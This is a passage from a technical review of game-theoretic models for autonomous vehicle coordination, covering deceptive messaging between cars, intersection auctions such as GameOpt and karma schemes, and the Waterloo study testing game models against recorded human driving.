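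Such a small shift can matter because the model counts a collision as 10,000 seconds of delay. When the cars are almost level, yielding delays the front car by about 1.35 seconds. It therefore passes only if it estimates that the chance the other car has already decided to pass is below 1.35/10,000, or about 1 in 7,400.

In the simulations, honest sharing reduced the range of gaps at which the front car needlessly yielded, compared with having no radio link. Deception widened that range again and made the outcome worse than having no link. It also made collisions more likely when the gap was close to 15 metres, where the car behind may either pass or yield. Li, Huang and colleagues ran only 30 trials for each uncertain condition, too few to estimate a collision rate. With position errors this small, the false position can change decisions only when the cars are almost level or about 15 metres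 apart, whereas the false announcement can change them at any gap.

They expect cars to stop believing each other's messages and rely on their own sensors. The loss compared with cars without radio would then last only as long as the front car trusts the messages.

### Ways to make lying less useful

A receiver can check messages against its own sensors. Averaging ten readings can probably reveal a 0.2-metre shift in a reported position that a single reading can't, because random errors largely cancel and the shift does not. Averaging fails if the sensor's own error also persists from one reading to the next.

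An operator can also adjust speed limits and safety gaps to make honesty the better choice. In the earlier example of two cars due 1 second apart with a required gap of 1.5 seconds, the later car loses 0.5 seconds by being honest. If the required gap is 1 second, it loses nothing and has no reason to lie, though a shorter gap leaves less room for errors.

Another approach is to treat every message as possibly false. *Decision-Making under Deception at Intersections* (2026) uses a Bayesian game, in which players assign probabilities to what they cannot observe. The game's penalties for delay, discomfort and danger change with the probability of deception and with which car is ahead. In its simulations, yielding according to the equilibrium substantially reduced the harm from deception. *Strategic Coalition-Based Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles Under Deceptive Behaviour at Intersections*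 (2026) extends the approach to four vehicles. As deception increased, fixed rules caused more delay or more conflicting moves. Grouping vehicles by direction and deciding for each group led to far fewer unsafe simultaneous moves than letting each vehicle decide alone.

Cars can also misreport their preferred times to a computer that assigns crossing times. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* analyses two cars that each report when they prefer to cross, and the car that reports the earlier time goes first. Suppose each takes 4 seconds to cross, and car 1 prefers to cross at second 10 and car 2 at second 11. If both report truthfully, car 2 waits until about second 14. If car 2 reports 9.9 instead, it goes first and crosses 1.1 seconds earlier than it prefers, rather than about 3 seconds later. Car 1 then has a reason to report an even earlier time.

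This undercutting stops at an equilibrium, for example when car 1 reports 8.9 and car 2 reports 9.0. Car 2 then crosses at about 12.9, which is 1.9 seconds late, but undercutting again would make it 2.2 seconds early. There are several equilibria, and in the fairest the cars cross at 8.5 and 12.5, each 1.5 seconds off its preferred time. The paper proposes a mechanism that submits reports on the cars' behalf and aims for this outcome, so that neither car has a reason to lie. The mechanism needs no payments, but it covers only two cars with the same cost function, and the cars must cross exactly at their assigned times.

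### When communication helps both drivers

Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling (2024), in *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users*, reached a more hopeful result. In their simulated lane change, a driver who wants to join a lane doesn't know whether the driver already there is paying attention or would tailgate in retaliation. The joining driver assumes a 75% chance that the other is attentive and a 60% chance that the other is cooperative.

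The study compared no communication, reading the other car's acceleration, and explicit signals such as eye contact and gestures. Cooperative drivers make a friendly gesture 80% of the time, and punitive drivers do so 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a friendly gesture raises the estimated chance that an attentive driver is cooperative from 60% to 86%.

Communication significantly raised the average payoffs of both drivers. When the drivers knew each other's preferences and physical limits, such as acceptable gaps and maximum acceleration, crashes and near misses fell by an average of 41%. Without this information, crashes fell by 36% but near misses rose by 17%, perhaps because the signals encouraged joining drivers to take more small risks. The 36% figure is based on few events, since crashes averaged only about a dozen per group even in the riskier setting.

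The main difference from the deception game is that Bitar and colleagues fix the signal probabilities in advance, so their drivers sometimes send misleading signals but never choose to lie for gain. The drivers' interests also overlap more. A punitive driver who doesn't want a car to join has little reason to invite it, while a car that wants to go first at a crossing always benefits if the other car believes it won't stop.

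The same distinction applies in the chicken table. A has no reason to announce "I will yield" and then go, because B would go too and they would crash. B can therefore believe an offer to yield, even from a selfish car, but it can't believe a claim to go first in the same way, because A would like B to believe that claim whatever A plans to do.

### Why a second-price auction rewards honesty

An auction discourages false claims to priority by charging the vehicle that goes first. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder goes first and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose that going first is worth 8 cents to vehicle A and 5 cents to vehicle B. If both bid honestly, A goes first, pays 5 cents and gains 3. A can't reduce the price by bidding less, because B's bid sets it, and if A bid below 5 cents, it would go second and lose the 3-cent gain. B would have to bid more than 8 cents to win,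 and would then pay 8 cents for something worth 5 to it.

Honest bidding is therefore a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better, though some may do equally well. If the winner paid its own bid instead, A would want to bid just above 5 and would have to guess B's bid.

*Auction-based autonomous intersection management* (Carlino, Boyles and Stone, 2013) simulated intersection auctions in which software "wallets" bid for the passengers. Drivers further back may add to the bid of the car at the front of their lane. For example, if the front car bids 30 cents and a car behind it adds 20, their total of 50 beats another lane's 40. They split the price of 40 cents in proportion to their bids, paying 24 and 16.

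This sharing weakens the incentive to bid honestly. If the front car had bid 45 cents alone, it would have won anyway, and the car behind would have paid about 12 cents for nothing. The car behind would have done better to bid zero.

The simulations covered 30,000 trips in each of four American cities. In Seattle, the average trip took 4,713 seconds when intersections served cars in order of arrival, 2,666 seconds with auctions, and 2,926 seconds when every driver had one equal vote. Most of the gain from auctions therefore came from serving the lanes with more demand. In Baton Rouge, trips took 14% longer with auctions than with order of arrival.

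### GameOpt: an auction for the order, then an optimiser for the speeds

Suriyarachchi, Chandra and colleagues (2022), in *GAMEOPT*, use an auction to set the crossing order and a separate program to choose speeds that carry it out. Cars within 150 metres of the intersection send their positions and speeds to a roadside computer, which calculates a bid for each:

bid = distance × (c − time to reach the intersection),

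where c is a constant. Waiting cars get a bonus. If a car with a high bid is stuck behind one with a low bid, it transfers part of its bid to the car in front.

The researchers want closer and faster cars to go first, but the published formula often does the opposite. With c = 15 and both cars at 10 metres per second, a car 20 metres away bids 20 × (15 − 2) = 260, while one 50 metres away bids 50 × (15 − 5) = 500. The formula may contain a misprint.

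The second program then chooses a target speed u for each car by minimising

0.7 × (u − speed limit)² + 0.3 × (u − current speed)².

The first term keeps traffic moving and the second saves fuel. With a limit of 20 metres per second, a car travelling at 10 would ideally aim for 17, but its maximum acceleration limits how much it can change its speed in one step. Cars in the same lane must also keep a safe gap, and a car may arrive at the intersection only after every conflicting car with higher priority has cleared it. Cars whose paths don't conflict may cross together.

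The program recalculates every 100 milliseconds, and each calculation took 1.16 milliseconds on average and 17.25 at most. Sorting the bids is fast, but comparing every possible order would quickly become too slow as the number of cars grows.

*GAMEOPT+* (Suriyarachchi, Chandra and colleagues, 2024) replaces the bid with a weighted sum of four features: closeness in time, closeness in distance, waiting time and the driver's assertiveness. Adding the terms also removes the problem with the earlier formula. The assertiveness score depends on the type of vehicle, for example 7 to 10 for ambulances and 1 to 5 for passenger cars. The computer tries several sets of weights, optimises the speeds for each resulting order and keeps the best result.

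### What the truthfulness result assumes

Both papers state that bidding one's true value is the dominant strategy. They use the payment rule from search engines' advertising auctions. If going first is worth a car's full value and going second is worth half of it, the car that goes first pays the other car's bid times the difference, one half.

If A's value is 8 and B's is 5, B gets 2.5 by bidding honestly and going second. If B bids 9 instead, it goes first and gains 5 but pays 8 × ½ = 4, which leaves 1. Without the payment, B would keep all 5 and so benefit from lying.

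In GameOpt, nobody collects this payment. The researchers interpret it as the risk of going early, but a car's actual collision risk may not equal a fraction of the next car's bid. If the two differ, the proof no longer rules out lying. The bids also depend on reported positions and speeds, which a car can falsify as in the deception game. The researchers also assume a perfect, instant radio link.

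The successor weakens the argument further. A driver can declare maximum assertiveness for free, and the computer picks the final order by comparing speeds and fuel use, so the highest bidder doesn't necessarily win. Its proof sketch also adds up separate auctions among groups of conflicting cars, but the groups overlap. For example, a northbound car conflicts with both eastbound and westbound traffic, which don't conflict with each other.

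The flow results are strong, at least in simulation. At up to 10,000 vehicles an hour, GameOpt was compared with well-tuned traffic lights and with order of arrival, and its successor with the same lights and with stop signs:

| | Throughput | Time near the intersection | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameOpt, against lights | +25% | −75% | −33% |
| GameOpt, against order of arrival | +174% | −81% | −66% |
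| GameOpt+, against lights | +25% | −70% | −50% |
| GameOpt+, against stop signs | +137% | −83% | −80% |

GameOpt+ also kept its performance when one pair of opposite roads carried four times as much traffic as the other, while the throughput of the fixed lights fell by about 20%.

There is less evidence on safety. The spacing constraints prevent collisions if every car follows its speed command, but neither paper reports collision rates. GameOpt warns that a false bid can make the computer slow a car so sharply that the one behind might hit it. The paper presents this as another reason to bid honestly, but when a car overbids, the danger is to others.

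### Objections to selling priority

When drivers bid money for right of way, those who can pay more get priority. Carlino and colleagues address this with "system bids", which multiply the bids of drivers who have waited a long time or could free a blocked lane. System bids made auctions 32% faster in Baton Rouge but 31% slower in Seattle.

Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, replace money with "karma" points. The car that bids more karma goes first and gives the points it bid to the other car, which can use them when it is in a hurry. This gives drivers a reason to yield to a stranger they will never meet again. In their model, self-interested cars did nearly as well as under the best centrally coordinated solution, provided they gave enough weight to the future.

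*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) proves that karma economies have a stable equilibrium and suggests redistributing karma when drivers' needs differ. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) reports an experiment in which 90% of human participants did better than under random allocation, and most of the others had stopped bidding.

*Pay for intersection priority* (2020) objects that first-price and second-price auctions need an operator who collects payments and takes money out of the system. Karma payments stay among the drivers, but they still require reliable accounts. Censi and colleagues suggest using the cryptographic tools behind blockchains to keep them.

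Even with a perfect account, a car that loses the auction can still drive on. Chandra and Manocha (2021) warn in *GamePlan* that an impatient driver with a small budget may falsify a bid to go first and cause a crash. An auction therefore needs some way to enforce its result, which the players in a non-cooperative game lack.

Human drivers without a wallet can't bid, so GamePlan, on which GameOpt builds, bids for them. It observes each car for 5 seconds, estimates how aggressive its driver is from signs such as speeding and overtaking, and lets the most aggressive go first. Chandra and Manocha report at least 10 to 20% fewer collisions and deadlocks than with learned and other game-theoretic methods, and demonstrated GamePlan in two real merging situations with human drivers. The method makes sense for an autonomous car deciding whether to let an aggressive driver pass. But if drivers learned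 that aggression gets them priority, they would have a reason to drive more aggressively.

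## Do these games predict human drivers? The Waterloo intersection study

An autonomous car that shares the road with people has to predict what they will do. If it turns left because it expects an oncoming driver to slow down, and the driver keeps going, they may crash. Most of the controllers described so far derive such predictions from payoffs that engineers chose by hand, and the leader-follower model was checked against only two scenes of real traffic. Laboratory experiments give another reason for doubt, because people in them often don't play the Nash equilibrium.

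*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) compared 25 game models with recordings of human drivers at a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada.

### The recordings and the two-layer game

The researchers filmed midday traffic with a drone, and a commercial service traced the paths of 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians. The intersection has traffic lights, but drivers still have to resolve some conflicts themselves. A driver turning left on green may have to find a gap in oncoming traffic, and one turning right on red has to watch for cars crossing from the left.

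For each vehicle turning left or right, Sarkar and Czarnecki set up a new game every second, covering the next five seconds. The players are the turning vehicle, the vehicles in lanes that cross its path and the vehicles directly ahead of those. (The paper gives the number of games as 12,526 in one place and about 23,000 in another.)

The game has two layers, following an idea from traffic psychology. A driver first chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting for oncoming traffic or making the turn, and then a trajectory, meaning an exact path and speed. Each manoeuvre has a normal version and an aggressive one, which involves accelerating or braking at 2 m/s² or more.

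The program solves the lower layer first. For example, if one car can turn or wait, and an approaching car can slow down or not, the program finds the trajectories the two drivers would choose for each of the four combinations, and the resulting payoffs. It then uses this two-by-two table of payoffs to predict the manoeuvres.

Since there are infinitely many possible trajectories, drivers can consider only a few. Sarkar and Czarnecki tried three versions of what they consider:

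- one typical trajectory along the centre of the lane
- the typical trajectory and the extremes, at the edges of the lane and at the highest and lowest speeds that fit the manoeuvre
- the typical trajectory and random variations around it

### Three payoffs with fixed weights

A driver's payoff is

0.25 × safety + 0.5 × pedestrians + 0.25 × progress.

The safety term runs from −1 to 1 and rises with the smallest distance to another vehicle. It is 0 when this distance equals the safe gap for the manoeuvre. The pedestrian term is −1 if the driver fails to wait for a pedestrian who has the right of way, and 1 otherwise. The progress term is the length of the trajectory divided by 100 metres, capped at 1. Sarkar and Czarnecki set the three weights themselves and gave the pedestrian term the largest.

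For example, a driver might choose between waiting and turning. Waiting is completely safe but makes no progress, so its utility is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Turning covers 30 metres and leaves exactly the safe gap, so its utility is 0 + 0.5 + 0.075 = 0.575. The driver should wait, but the difference is only 0.175. If a pedestrian with the right of way is crossing, the utility of turning falls to −0.425 and the difference grows to 1.175.

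### Why costly errors are rarer

Real drivers don't always choose the action with the highest payoff. In the quantal response model, the probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(a′)),

where u is the payoff and the sum runs over all the driver's actions. The parameter λ measures the driver's precision. At λ = 0 the driver picks at random, and as λ grows the driver almost always picks the best action.

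In the example, a driver with λ = 10 has a 1/(1 + e^1.75) chance of turning by mistake, or about 15%. With the pedestrian on the crossing, the chance falls to 1/(1 + e^11.75), or about 1 in 127,000. A driver with λ = 30 would turn by mistake in the first case only about 0.5% of the time.

The formula describes misjudgement better than inattention. A driver who hasn't seen the pedestrian won't be more careful just because a mistake would have serious consequences, so the model probably underestimates how often the rare errors that matter most for safety happen.

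### Three kinds of driver

The 25 models combine the assumptions about trajectories with three families of assumptions about how drivers choose manoeuvres.

In the ten non-strategic models, drivers consider only their own payoffs. An optimistic driver picks the action with the best possible outcome, and a pessimistic driver picks the one with the best worst-case outcome (maximin). In the earlier chicken table, the optimist goes because the other car might stop, and the pessimist stops because the other car might go. Both types make quantal errors.

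The ten mixed models combine these level-0 optimists or pessimists with level-1 drivers who respond to them. In the chicken table, a level-1 driver stops when expecting an optimist and goes when expecting a pessimist.

In the five Nash models, the manoeuvres form a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Drivers may depart from it by mistake, and a mistake is less likely the more it lowers their payoff. The trajectory layer is non-strategic in all three families, on the grounds that people can think through a few manoeuvres more easily than countless trajectories.

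### Which models did best

Sarkar and Czarnecki first measured how much payoff drivers gave up compared with the action each model recommended. They then estimated λ from these losses. The average loss is 1/λ, so a high λ means that drivers stayed close to the model.

They also calculated the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of estimated parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the model. A lower value is better. For a test on new data, they estimated the parameters from a random 75% of the data, calculated how likely each model made the manoeuvres in the other 25%, and repeated this 30 times. A manoeuvre to which a model gave an 80% chance adds ln 0.8 = −0.22 to its score, and one to which it gave 10% adds −2.30.

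The Nash models generally did best on all three measures. The best fit came from versions in which drivers considered the extreme trajectories as well as the typical one, with an AIC of −263.96 for an optimistic choice of trajectory and −267.56 for a pessimistic one. The optimistic version had the highest average λ, 190.8, which corresponds to an average loss of 1/190.8 = 0.005, or about 2 metres of progress.

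The Nash model with only the typical trajectory, though, predicted new data worse than any of the other 24. Sarkar and Czarnecki advise using a model from another family if a car's computer can consider only one trajectory for each driver. When drivers chose trajectories pessimistically, random variations also predicted better than the extremes, so the version with the lowest AIC was not the best at prediction.

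In the mixed models, about 52% of drivers reasoned at level 1. (The paper's formula uses the same symbol for the share at level 0, but the split is nearly even either way.)

The measure of loss makes the Nash models look better than they are. When a game has several equilibria, Sarkar and Czarnecki compare the driver's action with the closest equilibrium. In the chicken table, the driver goes in one equilibrium and stops in the other, so the loss is zero whatever the driver does. A non-strategic model predicts only one action, so it can be wrong.

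This advantage seems to carry over to the AIC. Probabilities of manoeuvres can't exceed 1, so a likelihood calculated from them would give a positive AIC. The negative values suggest that the researchers used the sizes of the losses instead. The test on new data is fairer, because a Nash model that allows both actions in the chicken table gives each a probability of 50%, which lowers its score. The Nash models still did best on this test, except for the version with one trajectory.

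### When drivers made larger errors

The situation affected λ much more than the choice of model did. These are the values for the Nash model with optimistic trajectory choice and extreme trajectories. The last column converts the loss 1/λ into metres of progress:

| Situation | λ | Equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing to turn left | 27.7 | 14 m |
| Turning left | 56.8 | 7 m |
| Preparing to turn right | 79.0 | 5 m |
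| Turning right | 385.9 | 1 m |
| Green for at least 10 more seconds | 37.7 | 11 m |
| Less than 10 seconds until green | 263.4 | 2 m |
| Pedestrian present | 57.1 | 7 m |
| No pedestrian | 90.1 | 4 m |

Drivers matched the model most closely when they had little to decide, such as when waiting at a red light. They departed from it most when preparing to turn left or when they had a green light, situations where drivers have to work out among themselves who goes first. An overall average that includes cars waiting at red lights therefore gives little information about contested crossings.

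No model was best in every situation. For aggressive manoeuvres, an optimistic non-strategic model had the highest λ. The assumption about how drivers choose trajectories also affected the results, but less than the situation did.

### How far the result carries

The Waterloo data differ from the encounters that most intersection games describe. Qin and colleagues found that 63.5% of the studies they reviewed concern crossings without signals, but the Waterloo intersection had traffic lights. Most of the examples so far involve two cars going straight on crossing roads, and at Waterloo the lights kept such cars apart. Sarkar and Czarnecki set up games only for turning vehicles, which usually have to give way, so the rules often made the order of crossing clear.

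The result also isn't enough to judge the level-k controllers, because the Waterloo models differ from them. In the simulation papers, a level-0 car treats every other car as a stationary obstacle, while level-0 drivers in the Waterloo study are optimists or pessimists. These rules can lead to different predictions at level 0 and at the levels above it. The Waterloo models also stop at level 1, so they leave out the bold level-2 driver.

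The ranking might also depend on the weights. Sarkar and Czarnecki used only one set of weights and suggested learning them from data in future work.

### Estimating the payoffs from what drivers do

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, took up that suggestion. They asked which weights would make a driver's observed action the best one. Suppose a driver waits to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Waiting has a safety value of 0.5 and a progress value of 0.1, and turning has −0.9 and 1. If w is the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on progress, waiting is the best response when

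0.5w + 0.1(1 − w) ≥ −0.9w + (1 − w),

which means that w is at least 0.39.

Such weights existed for every observed action under every model, so this step can't show that any of the models is wrong. The estimated weights clustered near 0 and 1, which the researchers interpret as drivers focusing on either safety or progress. The method probably exaggerates this clustering because, among all the weights that fit, it picks the one that gives the observed action the highest payoff. It would choose w = 1 for the driver who waited, and w = 0 if that driver had turned.

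A more demanding test was whether the weights help predict new decisions. The researchers trained a regression tree to predict a driver's weights from speed, type of manoeuvre and traffic situation. They tested it on 1,667 games at an intersection, 2,441 at a roundabout and 288 at a pedestrian crossing. The predicted weights made every type of model, including level-k, Nash and Stackelberg models, more accurate than equal weights on safety and progress did. Faster drivers tended to put less weight on safety.

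Sarkar and colleagues also tried replacing the weights with a threshold, so that a driver considers only safety until an action is safe enough, and then only progress. The threshold predicted better than the weights at the pedestrian crossing but worse at the intersection and the roundabout. Payoffs that fit the situation thus improve predictions whichever game a designer uses, so it is risky to rank games under one fixed set of weights. A rule that always has the driver wait did worse overall than the games.

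### A simple rule against the equilibria

Between these two studies, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, tested models in which drivers make a new decision every two seconds for six seconds. They used 1,414 turns from Waterloo and 264 from inD, a dataset recorded at German intersections. A model matched a game if its predictions included the observed behaviour for at least one choice of the drivers' safety thresholds.

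The simplest model is an accommodating driver, who waits as long as waiting is safe enough and otherwise proceeds. It is a level-0 rule, since it ignores what the other driver wants. The level-1 model responds to such drivers and to their opposites, who proceed whenever that is safe enough. The table also includes a Nash equilibrium in which drivers accept any action that is safe enough for them, and the usual quantal level-k model:

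| Model | Waterloo, left turns | Waterloo, right turns | Germany, left turns | Germany, right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating rule | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
| Safe-enough equilibrium | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |
| Level-1 model | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Quantal level-k, λ = 0.5 | 34% | 43% | 38% | 44% |

The equilibrium did better than level-k reasoning in three columns and tied in the fourth, much as in 2020. But it matched the games mainly when the researchers assumed that drivers had very low safety thresholds, on average between −0.84 and −0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. With a threshold that low, almost any action counts as safe, so the model rules out little. For this reason, Sarkar and colleagues consider the level-1 model more reasonable. Another equilibrium, in which drivers may choose any good trajectory within the equilibrium manoeuvre, matched only 22 to 45% of the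 games.

The study's method put the quantal level-k model at a disadvantage. The researchers took its λ, 0.5 or 1, from earlier work instead of estimating it, and they counted a match only if the model gave the observed action a probability of at least 50%. For example, if λ = 1 and one of three actions has a utility 0.5 higher than the other two, that action gets a probability of only 45% and could never count as a match.

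The accommodating rule performed best mostly because turning drivers usually give way. This doesn't contradict the poor result of "always wait" in 2023, because the accommodating driver can also proceed, and the researchers chose the threshold after seeing what the driver did. They point out that the accommodating and non-accommodating rules together cover every observed decision, but this is weak evidence because one rule prefers waiting, the other prefers going, and drivers could only wait or go.

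A model that predicts human drivers well may not be safe for controlling a car. In simulations of a car merging into a turning lane just before an intersection, the level-1 model led to crashes in 5.2% of runs, compared with 0.7% for the safe-enough equilibrium. However, the equilibrium had an advantage because each driver knew the other's safety threshold.

### Drivers who expect others to make mistakes

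In the Nash models of 2020, drivers make mistakes but do not expect them from others, whereas in a quantal response equilibrium they take each other's errors into account. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) applies this equilibrium to cars that cut in on a highway. The driver who wants to cut in estimates the probability that the other driver will yield and uses it to calculate the expected payoff.

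In the chicken table, if A goes, B's payoff is −100 for going and −5 for stopping. B should stop, but if its λ is 0.02, it goes by mistake with a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.9), about 13%. A's expected payoff from going is then −13, so A does better to stop. If B's λ is 0.05, the probability of a mistake falls below 1%, and A should go.

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, modeled a left-turning car and an oncoming one with a quantal response equilibrium. The turning car has three possible accelerations and the oncoming car five. From recorded trajectories, a neural network learned the drivers' precision and the weights on safety, efficiency and traffic rules, all of which could vary with the situation. In simulation, the model was more realistic than ordinary Nash models. This agrees with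 the Waterloo finding that a Nash equilibrium needs an allowance for error. However, part of the gain may come from the learned weights, which also improved every model in the 2023 study.

### Do drivers move at the same time or in turn?

The Waterloo games assume that drivers choose at the same time. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) examined when drivers changed speed in 11,879 encounters from six sets of recordings. They counted two changes as concurrent if they began within 0.4 seconds of each other.

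Drivers on conflicting paths acted concurrently in 34 to 55% of encounters and in turn in 34 to 53%, depending on the recordings. In most of the rest, only one driver changed speed. When drivers acted in turn, the order stayed stable in 83 to 96% of cases, as it would with a fixed leader and follower. So neither a simultaneous game nor a leader-follower game fits all encounters.

When one driver moved first, the other responded measurably in only about 41% of the cases that the researchers could assess. Around 64% of these responses came within 0.4 seconds, which is fast for a human reaction, so some of these drivers were probably responding to the same event rather than to each other. Li, Nie and colleagues also caution that the timing of speed changes doesn't show how drivers make their decisions.

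### Games compared with models that use no game

A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), cites early work on highway merging in which a game explained drivers' behaviour better than a fixed threshold for acceptable gaps. A broader comparison at city intersections comes from Khakpour and colleagues, whose differential game of drivers in Washington, D.C. was too lenient about crashes. They tested it against four alternatives:

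- SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with fixed rules for following, priority and gaps
- a driver model based on inverse reinforcement learning
- an "independent" version of their own model, in which each driver reacts to a fixed forecast of the others
- a "cooperative" version, in which all drivers minimise their total cost

All models except SUMO could use the same lane routes as the game, and SUMO ran on a network with the same geometry. The researchers calibrated each model on nine tenths of the traffic scenes and predicted the remaining tenth, rotating until they had covered all 819 vehicles. The models received each vehicle's route and starting state but not its destination point. These are the average position errors:

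| Model | All 819 vehicles | 521 vehicles with another nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Nash game | 7.45 m | 7.62 m |
| Cooperative | 7.77 m | 8.04 m |
| Independent | 7.78 m | 8.09 m |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 8.38 m | 8.55 m |
| SUMO | 11.06 m | 10.68 m |

The game predicted best. It beat the independent version, which has no game, by 0.47 metres for vehicles that had another one nearby and by 0.07 metres for the rest. This is good evidence that drivers anticipate each other's reactions, but the effect is small. The game beat SUMO by 3.61 metres and the independent version beat it by 3.28, so most of the improvement came from the description of how people steer, accelerate and keep their distance.

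The three versions of the model fit their calibration data almost equally well, with errors of 1.00, 1.03 and 1.05 metres. Only their predictions differed noticeably, which is another reason to give more weight to the Waterloo test on new data than to the AIC. With each vehicle's final position as an added input, the five models had similar errors on 96 new vehicles, between 4.09 and 4.41 metres, and none was significantly better than the others.

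An error of 7 metres is large for deciding right of way, because the new vehicles averaged only 3.2 metres per second. At that speed, 7 metres takes more than two seconds to cover, which is enough to reverse the order in which two cars reach a conflict point. About 90% of the squared error lay along the path, so the model mostly got the timing wrong, partly because the recordings did not include the traffic lights' phases. The predictions also relied on a single moment, whereas a car on the road can correct its forecast as it watches the other driver.

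Three of the four intersections had signals. Drivers going straight through the one without signals put about three times as much weight on avoiding conflicts as those going straight through the others. But that intersection supplied only 116 of the 819 vehicles, and the groups compared were small.
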